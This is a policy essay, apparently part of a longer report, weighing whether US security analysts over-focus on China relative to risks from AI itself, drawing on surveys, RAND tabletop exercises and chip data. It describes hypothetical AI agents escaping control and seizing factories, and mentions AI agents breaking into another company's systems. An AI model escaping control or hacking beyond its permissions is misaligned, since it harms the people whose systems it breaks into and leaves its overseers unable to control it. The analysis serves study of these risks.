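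The argument over chip exports in 2025 shows how a lead over China can go from being a measure of American security to being the goal. After President Trump lifted a ban on selling certain Nvidia chips to China, security experts and former officials wrote to the commerce secretary in protest. According to Phenomenal World (2025), they said the decision "endangers the United States’ economic and military edge in artificial intelligence". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded Trump that America was better off if China depended on American chips. Both sides were arguing about America's position relative to China. A lead may well make Americans safer, but that case still requires an explanation of which harms it prevents.

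Analysts can also treat test scores as a measure of danger. Remler reports that leading Chinese models solve about 50 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing software faults, while leading American models solve more than 55 percent. He takes this and a similar test as evidence that Chinese models are already useful to China's armed forces. Later he cites the same SWE-Bench Pro scores to show that the models can handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks, which doesn't match his first figure.

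Even a precise score would be only indirect evidence of military usefulness. Remler acknowledges that jamming, old software and commanders' reluctance to trust AI would slow its use in war.

If capability were the only measure of danger, American models would rank first. On CyBench, a set of hacking problems, Remler finds that OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete some tasks by itself that a mid-level human operator might perform. Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 could handle simple problems but needed human help with complicated attacks. To rank China first, an analyst has to add intent. With made-up values on the scale used earlier for Singer's formula, the calculation might look like this:

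Perceived threat from American models = 0.9 × 0 = 0

Perceived threat from Chinese models = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

The zero is reasonable if it describes the American government's intentions towards its own citizens. But some people who can use an American model have hostile intentions, as the automated hacking campaign showed, and the zero doesn't account for faults in the model itself. Counting capabilities therefore can't turn danger from AI into danger from China unless analysts also look only for hostile owners.

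Benchmark scores are a poor guide even to which country is ahead, because a country could lead on every benchmark and still lose the competition for users. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the lead on benchmarks changes hands monthly and gives no lasting advantage. It distinguishes a race to reach a benchmark first from a contest to get the most people using one's technology, and says the United States has put much of its effort into the first and into an arms race, while China increasingly competes for users and new applications.

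### The worst case abroad and at home

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation. It asked Congress to fund the program in order to race to acquire AGI. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare" and objected that the commission had shown little about what China was trying to do.

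The commission's supporters could reply that they don't need proof, because if coming second would be disastrous, even a small chance that China is racing for AGI could justify an expensive response. But a crash programme, like mobilising an army, could cause its own disaster, an AGI that nobody can control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has a 10 percent chance of getting AGI first unless the United States races, and that the harm to the United States would be 100. The expected loss from not racing is 10. If racing removes that danger but creates a 15 percent chance of losing control of an American AGI, with the same harm of 100, the expected loss from racing is 15. Racing would then be the worse choice, but it would be the better one if the chance of losing control were 5 percent.

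The original Manhattan Project shows that people can consider both danger from an enemy and danger from the technology itself. American scientists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The project continued even after American investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller had also suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues were in a hurry, but they did the calculations and found that this was extremely unlikely.

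Remler applies different standards to the two countries' models. He argues that Western researchers have concentrated on American systems, "inflating the risks of technology built under the rule of law". He says American developers publish more about their models and let outsiders test them. That is good reason to expect someone to find a fault and make the company fix it, but it doesn't show that the fault is small.

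His judgement of Chinese companies is sometimes harsher than his evidence supports. He concludes that they "have done nothing" about biological risks, but he also reports that several Chinese models released in late 2025 refuse most harmful questions about biology. He thinks the companies were patching their models to do better on published tests. That may be true, but fixing problems found by public tests is still doing something about the risks, and the companies' response is a reason to publish more tests.

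The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 fits the five-step explanation less well than it might appear to. It ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". Pentagon officials had clearly heard of misalignment and decided to accept some of it, so their training can't have hidden it from them. Whether they were right depends on the system. Imperfect alignment might be tolerable in a program that orders spare parts and disastrous in one that chooses targets, even if fixing either would take the same three months. A single ranking can't be right for both unless delay always does more harm than imperfect alignment.

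Intelligence analysts don't always assume the worst about China. The U.S. Intelligence Community judged in March 2026 that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. It also warned against assuming that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States. In these documents, worst-case thinking is more prominent in recommendations from commissions and think tanks than in intelligence estimates, as one would expect if it is more a habit of planning than of estimating.

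### A larger lead as the remedy

Many of these documents treat America's lead over China as the main protection against danger from AI. An early example is the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commission warned that "China’s plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal money for AI research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Each of these measures would strengthen the United States or slow China.

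Transformer offers a different explanation for such advice. Industry insiders made up much of the commission, and AI companies had an obvious interest in higher government spending. A worried analyst and a company looking for contracts could make the same recommendation, so readers can't tell the motive from the text alone. The commission also addressed the technology's own dangers. Its report had a chapter on how to establish justified confidence in AI systems, and it urged the United States to affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

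The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compares AI to the space race and says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Lawfare objects that the AI race has no clear end, whereas the space race ended when astronauts put a flag on the Moon. It accepts that being ahead has some benefits, but not that they justify abandoning the cost-benefit analysis that regulators apply to every other technology.

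Lawfare proposes a broader definition of leadership, in which American AI would be more useful, reliable and safe as well as more capable. Fixing a misaligned model would then extend the American lead even if it delayed the next release. An official could still aim to stay ahead of China without treating every safety test as a loss.

Remler's work illustrates several of the earlier steps, but he rejects the last one. He would measure what each Chinese model can do and when it passes a dangerous threshold, rather than the size of the American lead. He argues that a Chinese model that can carry out a cyber attack by itself endangers Americans even if American models are far better. Officials who watch the lead may also become complacent when it grows or give up when it shrinks.

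That method would work equally well for American models, but Remler uses it to decide how to act against China. He thinks the most effective policies are those that "degrade China’s overall capacity to develop and use AI". A weaker Chinese AI industry would reduce some of the dangers he describes, including Chinese surveillance and cyber attacks, but not the danger of an AI accident in California.

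The U.S. Intelligence Community says that America's lead in AI is driving other powers to build their own AI industries. If so, some of the foreign progress that analysts record as a challenge to the United States is partly a response to American success.

### Policies aimed at American developers

By one count, the AI Action Plan names China only twice. This is weak evidence that its writers had other dangers in mind, because a document about winning a race can be about a rival while rarely naming it. Remler notes that under the plan, the government was to examine the security risks of advanced Chinese models and enforce controls on AI chips more strictly. But the government was also to get better at responding to AI incidents, which would be just as useful if an American system went wrong.

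The White House went further in autumn 2026. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Days later Trump announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

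These measures apply to American companies and don't depend on a foreign enemy. Safety teams and auditors could look for misaligned models, poor containment and weak safeguards against criminals. The measures also give the official who coordinates the intelligence agencies a role in overseeing companies that those agencies would not normally study. Their effect will depend on what the standards require and whether companies keep promises that aren't legally binding.

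China still affects how far the administration is willing to restrict AI. In early November, Reuters reported that Trump did not mind "guardrails" on AI as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

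## Do analysts in fact worry more about China than about the technology?

Official documents contain what governments chose to publish, which may not be what the people who wrote them believe. A confidential survey and a series of crisis exercises are better evidence of their views.

### What practitioners said in confidence

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey of 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The team sent 350 invitations and collected answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of those who replied, 87 percent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Almost half of that 87 percent had worked in the Department of Defense, and about a fifth in an intelligence agency.

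Respondents ranked their top three threats from AI to US national security. Four answers stood out.

| Threat | Respondents who put it in their top three |
| --- | --- |
| Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
| Automated disinformation and manipulation | 51% |
| Cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems | 39% |
| People gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |

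Respondents most often chose an enemy's misuse of AI, as one would expect from people who look for hostile actors, but that enemy could as easily be Russia or a terrorist group as China. Almost two in five chose ceding agency to AI, which can happen without an enemy. The two percentages add up to 111, so at least 11 percent of respondents chose both.

The respondents took loss of control seriously. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and 87 percent of them put the chance at 10 percent or higher. Their estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent.

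Far fewer respondents, 26 percent, saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a disaster killing over 10 million people before 2050. Many must therefore think that AI could escape human control without killing that many people. Some may also have read "outside human control" loosely. Respondents could disagree about whether it covers a program that kept running for an afternoon after its operators tried to stop it, which could explain part of the spread in the answers.

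On military uses of AI, the respondents worried most about their own side. Their top-ranked risk was that AI would speed up operations beyond commanders' ability to control them, and 62 percent put it in their top three. Weapons that kill without human authorisation came second, and an adversary's AI eroding American technological superiority came third. The 42 people who answered the section on nuclear weapons mostly feared nuclear use caused by an error or a false warning, rather than a deliberate attack.

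Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked directly about China. Of the respondents, 54 percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7 percent expected it to lower the risk, and 27 percent were unsure. This result doesn't separate fear of China from fear of the technology, because someone who thinks an American system might misread a radar signal and start a war would also say that AI raises the risk. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed.

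They were also not eager to race. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 32 percent favoured safety, 29 percent favoured speed and 38 percent wanted a balance. In written comments, some respondents emphasised winning the competition, while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if that meant losing some capability.

The shift from "adversary" to "China" is clearest in the IST team's own commentary. After reporting that adversarial misuse came first, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss US-China tension, Chinese military cooperation with Russia, Chinese military purchasing and the shrinking gap between Chinese and American models. All of these may be worth worrying about, but a respondent who had in mind a terrorist using a biology model was not expressing concern about any of them.

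### How far to trust the survey

The IST team recruited people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others, rather than drawing names at random from the whole profession. More than 93 percent of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Over half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, compared with 16 percent for intelligence. Analysts who have spent their careers on other subjects, such as Chinese submarines, might give quite different answers.

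The people who ignored the invitation could change the results a good deal. Suppose that only 15 percent of the other 239 people would have put ceding agency to AI in their top three. The figure for everyone invited would then be

(0.39 × 111 + 0.15 × 239) ÷ 350 = about 23 percent

instead of 39 percent. The share choosing adversarial misuse could also be wrong, in either direction, but people who care about the hazards of AI seem especially likely to spend up to 50 minutes on a survey about them.

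The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) unless there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST's policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions. A supporter can still affect which subjects a survey covers and who is willing to answer it, and this survey included several questions about catastrophe and loss of control. All respondents saw the answers in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top of each list.

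Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 61 percent of survey respondents with usable answers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk and the acceptable level, so the 61 percent is about 34 people, less than a third of the full sample.

Most of these weaknesses would make the respondents look more worried about the technology than their profession is, so the survey can't show how common the worry is. It does show that people can have a long career in national security and still worry about the technology. Their answers weren't a reaction to OpenAI's disclosure that its own AI agents had broken into another company's systems, which came six days after the survey closed.

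The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show that security work makes people focus on adversaries. AI engineers or doctors might have put misuse first too.

### A cyberattack with no known attacker

An exercise can show how people reason before they know whether they have an enemy. In RAND's Day After AGI series, players respond to an invented AI crisis for two hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. They acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

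In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. The players don't learn who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's computers and have begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

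Players in every run debated who was behind the attack. Smith and colleagues listed the issues that determined the players' decisions, and the first was "Who, Exactly, Did This? Was There Any PRC [People's Republic of China] Involvement?" The players' preferred response depended heavily on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured |
| --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
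| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| An uncontrolled AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

Players thought the United States could not both confront China and work with it. It could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to share information about its computer networks. If American officials wrongly blamed China for an AI system's actions, they would lose the partner they needed most and might also start a war.

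The prominence of China doesn't prove that the players were biased, because a careful official has to ask who the culprit was when the right response depends on it. In spring 2025 governments had a long record of cyberattacks, while no AI system had done anything like this on its own. RAND's summary of the first turn mentions "implicated state actors" as well as the possible need to contain AI agents, so the scenario itself pointed towards a state. Smith and colleagues didn't report how likely players thought each culprit was, or how many suspected China first. RAND analysts picked out the key issues afterwards from notes of the discussion.

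A better test of bias is whether players change their minds when the evidence points away from China. The reports of attacks around the world pointed away from China, which would have little reason to attack everyone at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player starts out fairly sure China was responsible.

| Culprit | Chance at first | Probability of attacks worldwide if this culprit did it | Chance after the reports |
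| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 60% | 0.1 | 30% |
| Terrorists | 30% | 0.2 | 30% |
| Uncontrolled AI | 10% | 0.8 | 40% |

Suppose also that the losses to the United States depend on whether it chose the right response.

| | Loss if China did it | Loss if China did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confront China | 20 | 100 |
| Work with China | 80 | 30 |

At a 60 percent chance that China did it, confronting China has an expected loss of 52 and working with it has an expected loss of 60, so confrontation is slightly better. At 30 percent, the expected loss is 76 for confronting China and 45 for working with it, so working with China is much better. A player who kept the 60 percent estimate despite the reports would make a serious mistake, which would be evidence of bias.

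Asking about China is sensible because, with the same numbers, the expected loss would fall from 45 to 27 if investigators could identify the culprit with certainty before anyone acted. Players in every run wanted the government to get faster at tracing AI-enabled attacks, and these figures support that.

The players did adjust once they knew that no country was responsible. In all four runs they said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis. They also asked what the AI agents' motives might be. But they still wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos.

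This is encouraging, but the exercise made it easy for players to change their minds by telling them the answer after a week. In a real crisis, investigators might argue for months, and officials might already have sent ships towards Taiwan. The players had a partial solution in what they called no-regret measures, which would help no matter who was to blame. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure, cutting off data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

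### Who chooses the enemy in an exercise

The players in Robot Insurgency had to decide for themselves how much to suspect China, whereas the designers of many other exercises write China into the scenario in advance.

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it has already reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for help. The players could hardly avoid discussing China, so the frequency with which they did is not evidence of their habits.

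*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The players had the same facts about China but reached opposite conclusions, depending on how dangerous they thought the technology was.

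The direction of causation isn't certain. Some players may have started out wanting to beat China, then played down the safety risks because they got in the way. Even so, the split is hard to reconcile with a professional habit strong enough to push everyone towards the same answer.

RAND's own strategists are divided too. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than on winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it down. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, describe debates over AGI strategy as polarised.

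*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which somebody accidentally releases an AI-designed virus. The release causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. A main question for players was whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The capability they ranked highest was better biological surveillance and early warning, though analysts trained to look for hostile actors might be expected to concentrate on the people. Such surveillance would detect an outbreak from a laboratory leak as readily as one from an attack.

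These runs are only part of RAND's programme. Rich Girven of RAND wrote in October 2025 that the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, on subjects from economic disruption to rogue AI agents and geopolitical flashpoints. One, called Cyber Surprise, dealt with another cyber crisis. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now counts hundreds of simulations. Only a comparison across all of them would show how often players blame a rival when the scenario leaves the cause open.

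Other organisations choose different opponents.

- The US Army's second AI tabletop exercise brought Cyber Command together with executives from 14 technology companies. According to Breaking Defense, it was set in 2027, during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, with an adversary using AI to launch wave after wave of attacks on American military networks.
- In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, an AI agent played China. It went after the contractors who move American military supplies, then the data that their software relied on.
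- RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe the scenario, in which criminals exploit a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT.

The European exercises used the same Day After method as RAND's American ones, so the method doesn't require a hostile state. The Army has good reason to practise against one, because its job is to fight other armies. But officials who only take part in exercises against a foreign attacker will get little practice at recognising a crisis without one, so the exercises could create the habit of expecting an attacker as well as reveal it.

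### Other reasons for the focus on China

Analysts who do concentrate on China may do so for reasons other than their training. AI companies, politicians and funders all have reasons to emphasise China, and China's own actions have given analysts reasons to focus on it.

AI companies have used fear of China to ask for money and to resist regulation. Transformer traces the practice to at least 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill would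 "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules.

This is strong evidence that companies tried to exploit the rivalry, but weaker evidence that analysts got the idea of a rivalry from them. One of the officials who looked into Altman's story concluded it was a sales pitch. Companies also want different policies. Transformer notes that Anthropic has asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia calls such controls misguided, and each says its policy would help America compete.

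Lobbying could still affect analysts indirectly, because they depend on companies for technical knowledge. Several practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues complained that the government can't test AI systems itself and has to rely on what vendors tell it. One warned that companies could use this to put profit ahead of the public interest. Training and lobbying may also reinforce each other, since people whose job is to study rival countries will readily listen to a company that warns about one.

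Party politics explains US AI policies better than it explains why the US treats China as its rival. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because some officials feared that whoever built AGI first would dominate permanently. President Trump reversed several policies but still treated China as the opponent, and he used the idea of a race to justify fewer rules at home. His AI adviser said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, which is an argument for selling more of it abroad.

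Both parties have an incentive to talk about China. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. An official who is worried about misaligned American models might therefore present a testing programme as a way to beat China. If that happens often, public documents will overstate how much officials worry about China. The IST respondents, who answered in confidence, did express more concern about loss of control than appears in the annual threat assessments. But they were mostly AI specialists, who would probably express more concern in public too.

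Funders seem to have differing priorities. RAND's center paid for Robot Insurgency partly with gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that concentrates on global catastrophic risks. RAND says donors don't influence its findings, but they may still make some subjects easier to study, and a scenario about uncontrolled AI fits this donor's interests well. On its own, this money should lead RAND to pay more attention to danger from the technology.

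Transformer lists RAND and CSET among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's China policy. Coefficient Giving funds all three. People in those circles feared advanced AI and thought it would give its first owner a lasting advantage. The second belief is a reason to keep the technology from China, so a funder worried about AI catastrophe can add to concern about both the technology and China.

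The simplest explanation for worry about China is China's own conduct, which a competent analyst would not ignore. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* says that Chinese cyber capabilities have improved steadily for at least 15 years and argues that China is now ahead in some kinds of offensive operation. CSIS also cites a 2025 Microsoft report that Silk Typhoon, an espionage group backed by the Chinese state, had used stolen credentials to try to reach the customers of IT suppliers. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, Anthropic attributed the automated hacking campaign that used its model to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

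Dutch military intelligence has judged that China is "on an even footing" with the United States in cyberspace. Its officers don't answer to Congress or depend on American campaign donors, so American politics can't easily explain their view. Professional habit still could, because they also study foreign states for a living.

China's conduct also does not explain why analysts might worry less about the technology itself. Chinese hacking is a good reason to study Chinese hackers, but it does not show that American models are safe. If analysts neglect faults in American systems, the cause is more likely to be the law, their agencies' missions, a shortage of technical staff or their training.

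### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that a different group of people will be most concerned about China.

| Main cause | Who should be most concerned about China |
| --- | --- |
| Security training | People with long security careers, whatever their country, employer or party |
| Industry lobbying | People who depend on AI companies for money or information |
| Party politics | Supporters of one party, or officials speaking in public |
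| Funders' priorities | People whose funders care most about the rivalry |
| China's conduct | Anyone who knows the evidence, especially after a new Chinese operation |

The IST survey could provide a first look, since it recorded how long each person had served and in which fields. If training matters most, people with 20 years in government should choose adversarial threats more often than people with five. But fewer than 20 respondents listed intelligence as a field of expertise. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error on a result of 50 percent would be more than 20 percentage points.

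A larger study could borrow a method that psychologists use to detect bias. Researchers would describe an AI system that has shut down a hospital's computers for unknown reasons. They would tell a random half of the participants that a Chinese company built it, and the other half that an American company did. Everyone would then rate the danger to the United States from 0 to 100. Suppose security analysts and AI engineers gave these average ratings.

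| | Chinese company | American company | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security analysts | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| AI engineers | 60 | 45 | 15 |

Neither difference would prove bias by itself, because China's government has more power over its companies and an unexplained failure in a Chinese system is a little more likely to be deliberate. The extra 15 points among the analysts are more interesting, because analysts and engineers read the same description.

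Training might not account for those 15 points either, because people who already worry about foreign governments may be more likely to go into security work. Researchers could check by testing recruits before their training and again five years later. If the difference was already 30 points at the first test, the recruits had the habit before they were hired. If it grew from 15 to 30 between the tests, something about the job was responsible.

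Any stronger reaction to China among experienced analysts could come from knowledge rather than habit, since they read secret reports about Chinese operations that engineers never see. Researchers could repeat the test with an invented rival country in place of China. Nobody would have secret information about that country, so a stronger reaction among experienced analysts would be much better evidence of habit.

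## What is known about China's intentions in AI?

People who disagree about whether China is racing in AI are often talking about different aims. China may want to be the leading country in AI, as Japan once wanted to lead in cars and electronics. Its government may be trying to build AGI before anyone else. It may also plan to use a lead in AI to coerce other countries. A government could have any one of these aims without the others. It might want the world's best AI industry but care little about AGI, or it might have no AGI programme but still coerce its neighbours if one of its companies built AGI first.

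Each aim needs its own evidence. As with the military build-up in the Bayes' rule example, an observation is weak evidence of China's intentions if we would expect to see it whether or not China were hostile. "Hostile" here means intending to use AI to attack or coerce other countries.

### Does China want to lead in AI?

The Chinese government has openly stated its goals for AI since July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan's targets were to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

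People who see the plan as a warning point to its ambition and to its call for military and civilian developers to share AI technology, which could soon bring advances made for shops and hospitals to the armed forces. They also note that Chinese planners have met ambitious targets before, for instance in electric cars and solar panels. They think the United States should believe Beijing's stated aims, much as Bick and Potter think it should have believed Putin's.

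But in its 2017 plan, Beijing says only that it wants to lead in AI. Almost any large country that thought it could lead would want to, and the Trump administration's own AI plan is about winning a race. China would have written the 2017 plan whether or not it was hostile.

China's drive to make its own chips is harder to interpret. In testimony to a House committee on April 16, 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared the effort to the Manhattan Project (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). China had planned since 2014 to become a leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. According to Chan, the effort sped up sharply after the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from its chip manufacturer and the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022 and 2023.

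China would want a chip supply that no other country could cut off if it were preparing for war, but also if it were peaceful and its companies had just lost their suppliers. The timing fits the peaceful explanation slightly better, but the American restrictions can't be the whole reason, because the 2014 plan came before them.

### Is the Chinese government trying to build AGI first?

Some Chinese companies want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and was only a step towards artificial superintelligence.

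These statements are good evidence of the companies' intentions but weak evidence of the government's. American companies pursued AGI for years before Washington took much interest. Companies also have reasons to talk about AGI whatever their government intends, since it attracts investors and talented engineers. But analysts who worry about China can reply that the Communist Party has far more power over companies than Washington does. If DeepSeek came close to AGI, Beijing could take over the project within days, even if it had never planned to.

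Allegations of theft are a second reason for alarm. Chan was testifying at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". In May, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

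One method at issue is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. A company might open thousands of accounts with an American AI service, ask millions of questions, and train its own model to give similar replies. Chan says that Anthropic has attributed large campaigns of this kind to several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented other campaigns that spread requests over many accounts to hide their origin.

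These copying campaigns would probably have happened whether or not China was hostile, because a company that is short of chips can save a great deal of money by copying. The same is true of chip smuggling, which is very profitable. Those who find the campaigns alarming argue that Beijing could stop its companies if it wanted to, so theft on this scale shows that it is willing to break rules to get ahead. Copying, however, is a better way to catch up with a leader than to overtake one. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations of their own. Proof that a state agency had ordered the copying for a government AGI project would reveal much more about China's intentions.

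#### Could China hide an AGI project?

The Chinese government controls the press and can order companies to keep quiet. The Soviet Union hid the true size of its biological weapons programme for years. An AGI project might be even easier to hide, because it need not end in anything like a nuclear test that foreign instruments could detect. CNAS raises the possibility that the arrival of AGI will be "neither discrete nor observable". If China were hiding an AGI project, it would want Americans to read its public plans for smarter factories.

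Public plans can't show whether China has a secret AI project, because the government would publish similar documents either way. Physical evidence is more useful. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. A secret project the size of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre, would have needed about two-thirds of them. That would have left Chinese companies short of chips, and someone would probably have talked about it.

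A smaller project could escape notice, especially if its researchers found a way to build AGI with far fewer chips. In 1942, Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing, and analysts could watch for the same sign in China. Chinese AI companies still publish research papers and detailed technical reports, and often release their models. This makes it somewhat less likely that the government has moved its best people into secret work, but it doesn't rule out a secret project running alongside the public ones.

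#### Evidence that Beijing has other priorities

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers' goal is to use AI throughout the economy, "not to achieve AGI." He cites the 2017 plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative, which aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services. In his account, China's AI industry as a whole focuses on making models cheaper to run, getting more people to use them, and putting AI into machines such as cars and robots.

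Spending is better evidence than plans, because money spent on robots can't also go to an AGI project. Chan reports that AI for robots and other machines is a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

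Low spending might mean only that China can't afford a race. Chan himself says a shortage of chips and capital helped push Chinese companies towards efficiency and practical uses. A government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get enough chips might also encourage cheap models and robots while it waited for more.

China's chip purchases help to separate these explanations. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy with a licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his explanation that China was trying to build its own supply. The low number of orders is evidence against a sprint to AGI, because a government in a hurry to get there first would probably have bought as many H200s as it could. But it is not evidence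 against hostility, because a hostile government planning for a long rivalry might have refused the H200s to avoid depending on chips that Washington could cut off.

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, criticises the Trump administration in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. He argues that the United States and China are taking different paths to leadership. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which he wrote earlier with Mitre, counted at least five races, including contests to innovate, to use AI in national security organisations, to bring it into the economy and to shape the technology that other countries adopt. China could compete fiercely in most of these without trying to reach AGI first. Some of them would also suit a hostile China well, so Kahl's account of what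 China is racing towards does not imply that it is friendly.

Even an impressive Chinese model would not prove that the government was racing to the frontier of AI. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts a scenario in which Beijing races to the frontier with one in which it puts adoption first. In the second scenario, Beijing might still occasionally produce a large model to show progress and to spur the United States into concentrating on the frontier. An American analyst who took such a model as proof of a race would then reach the wrong conclusion, as Beijing intended.

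On balance, the evidence suggests that the Chinese government is not trying to build AGI first, although some Chinese companies are. Analysts should not be very confident in this conclusion, because much of the evidence comes from public sources and the government could change its mind quickly.

This judgement can change what the United States ought to do, especially when the decision is close. The earlier example of a crash programme assumed a 10 percent chance that China would get AGI first unless the United States raced. Racing was then the better choice if it brought a 5 percent chance of losing control of an American AGI. Evidence about Beijing's priorities might lower the 10 percent to 4 percent, including the chance that a Chinese company succeeds without government help. Racing would then be the worse choice, because its expected loss of 5 would exceed the expected loss of 4 from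 not racing. At either estimate, racing would still be better if the chance of losing control were 1 percent, and worse if it were 15 percent.

### Would China use a lead to coerce others?

American fears of a Chinese lead often rest on three beliefs that Transformer says became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release: AGI is close, it will arrive suddenly, and whoever has it first will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance over everyone else. If all three are true, even a modest chance that China would abuse its position is frightening.

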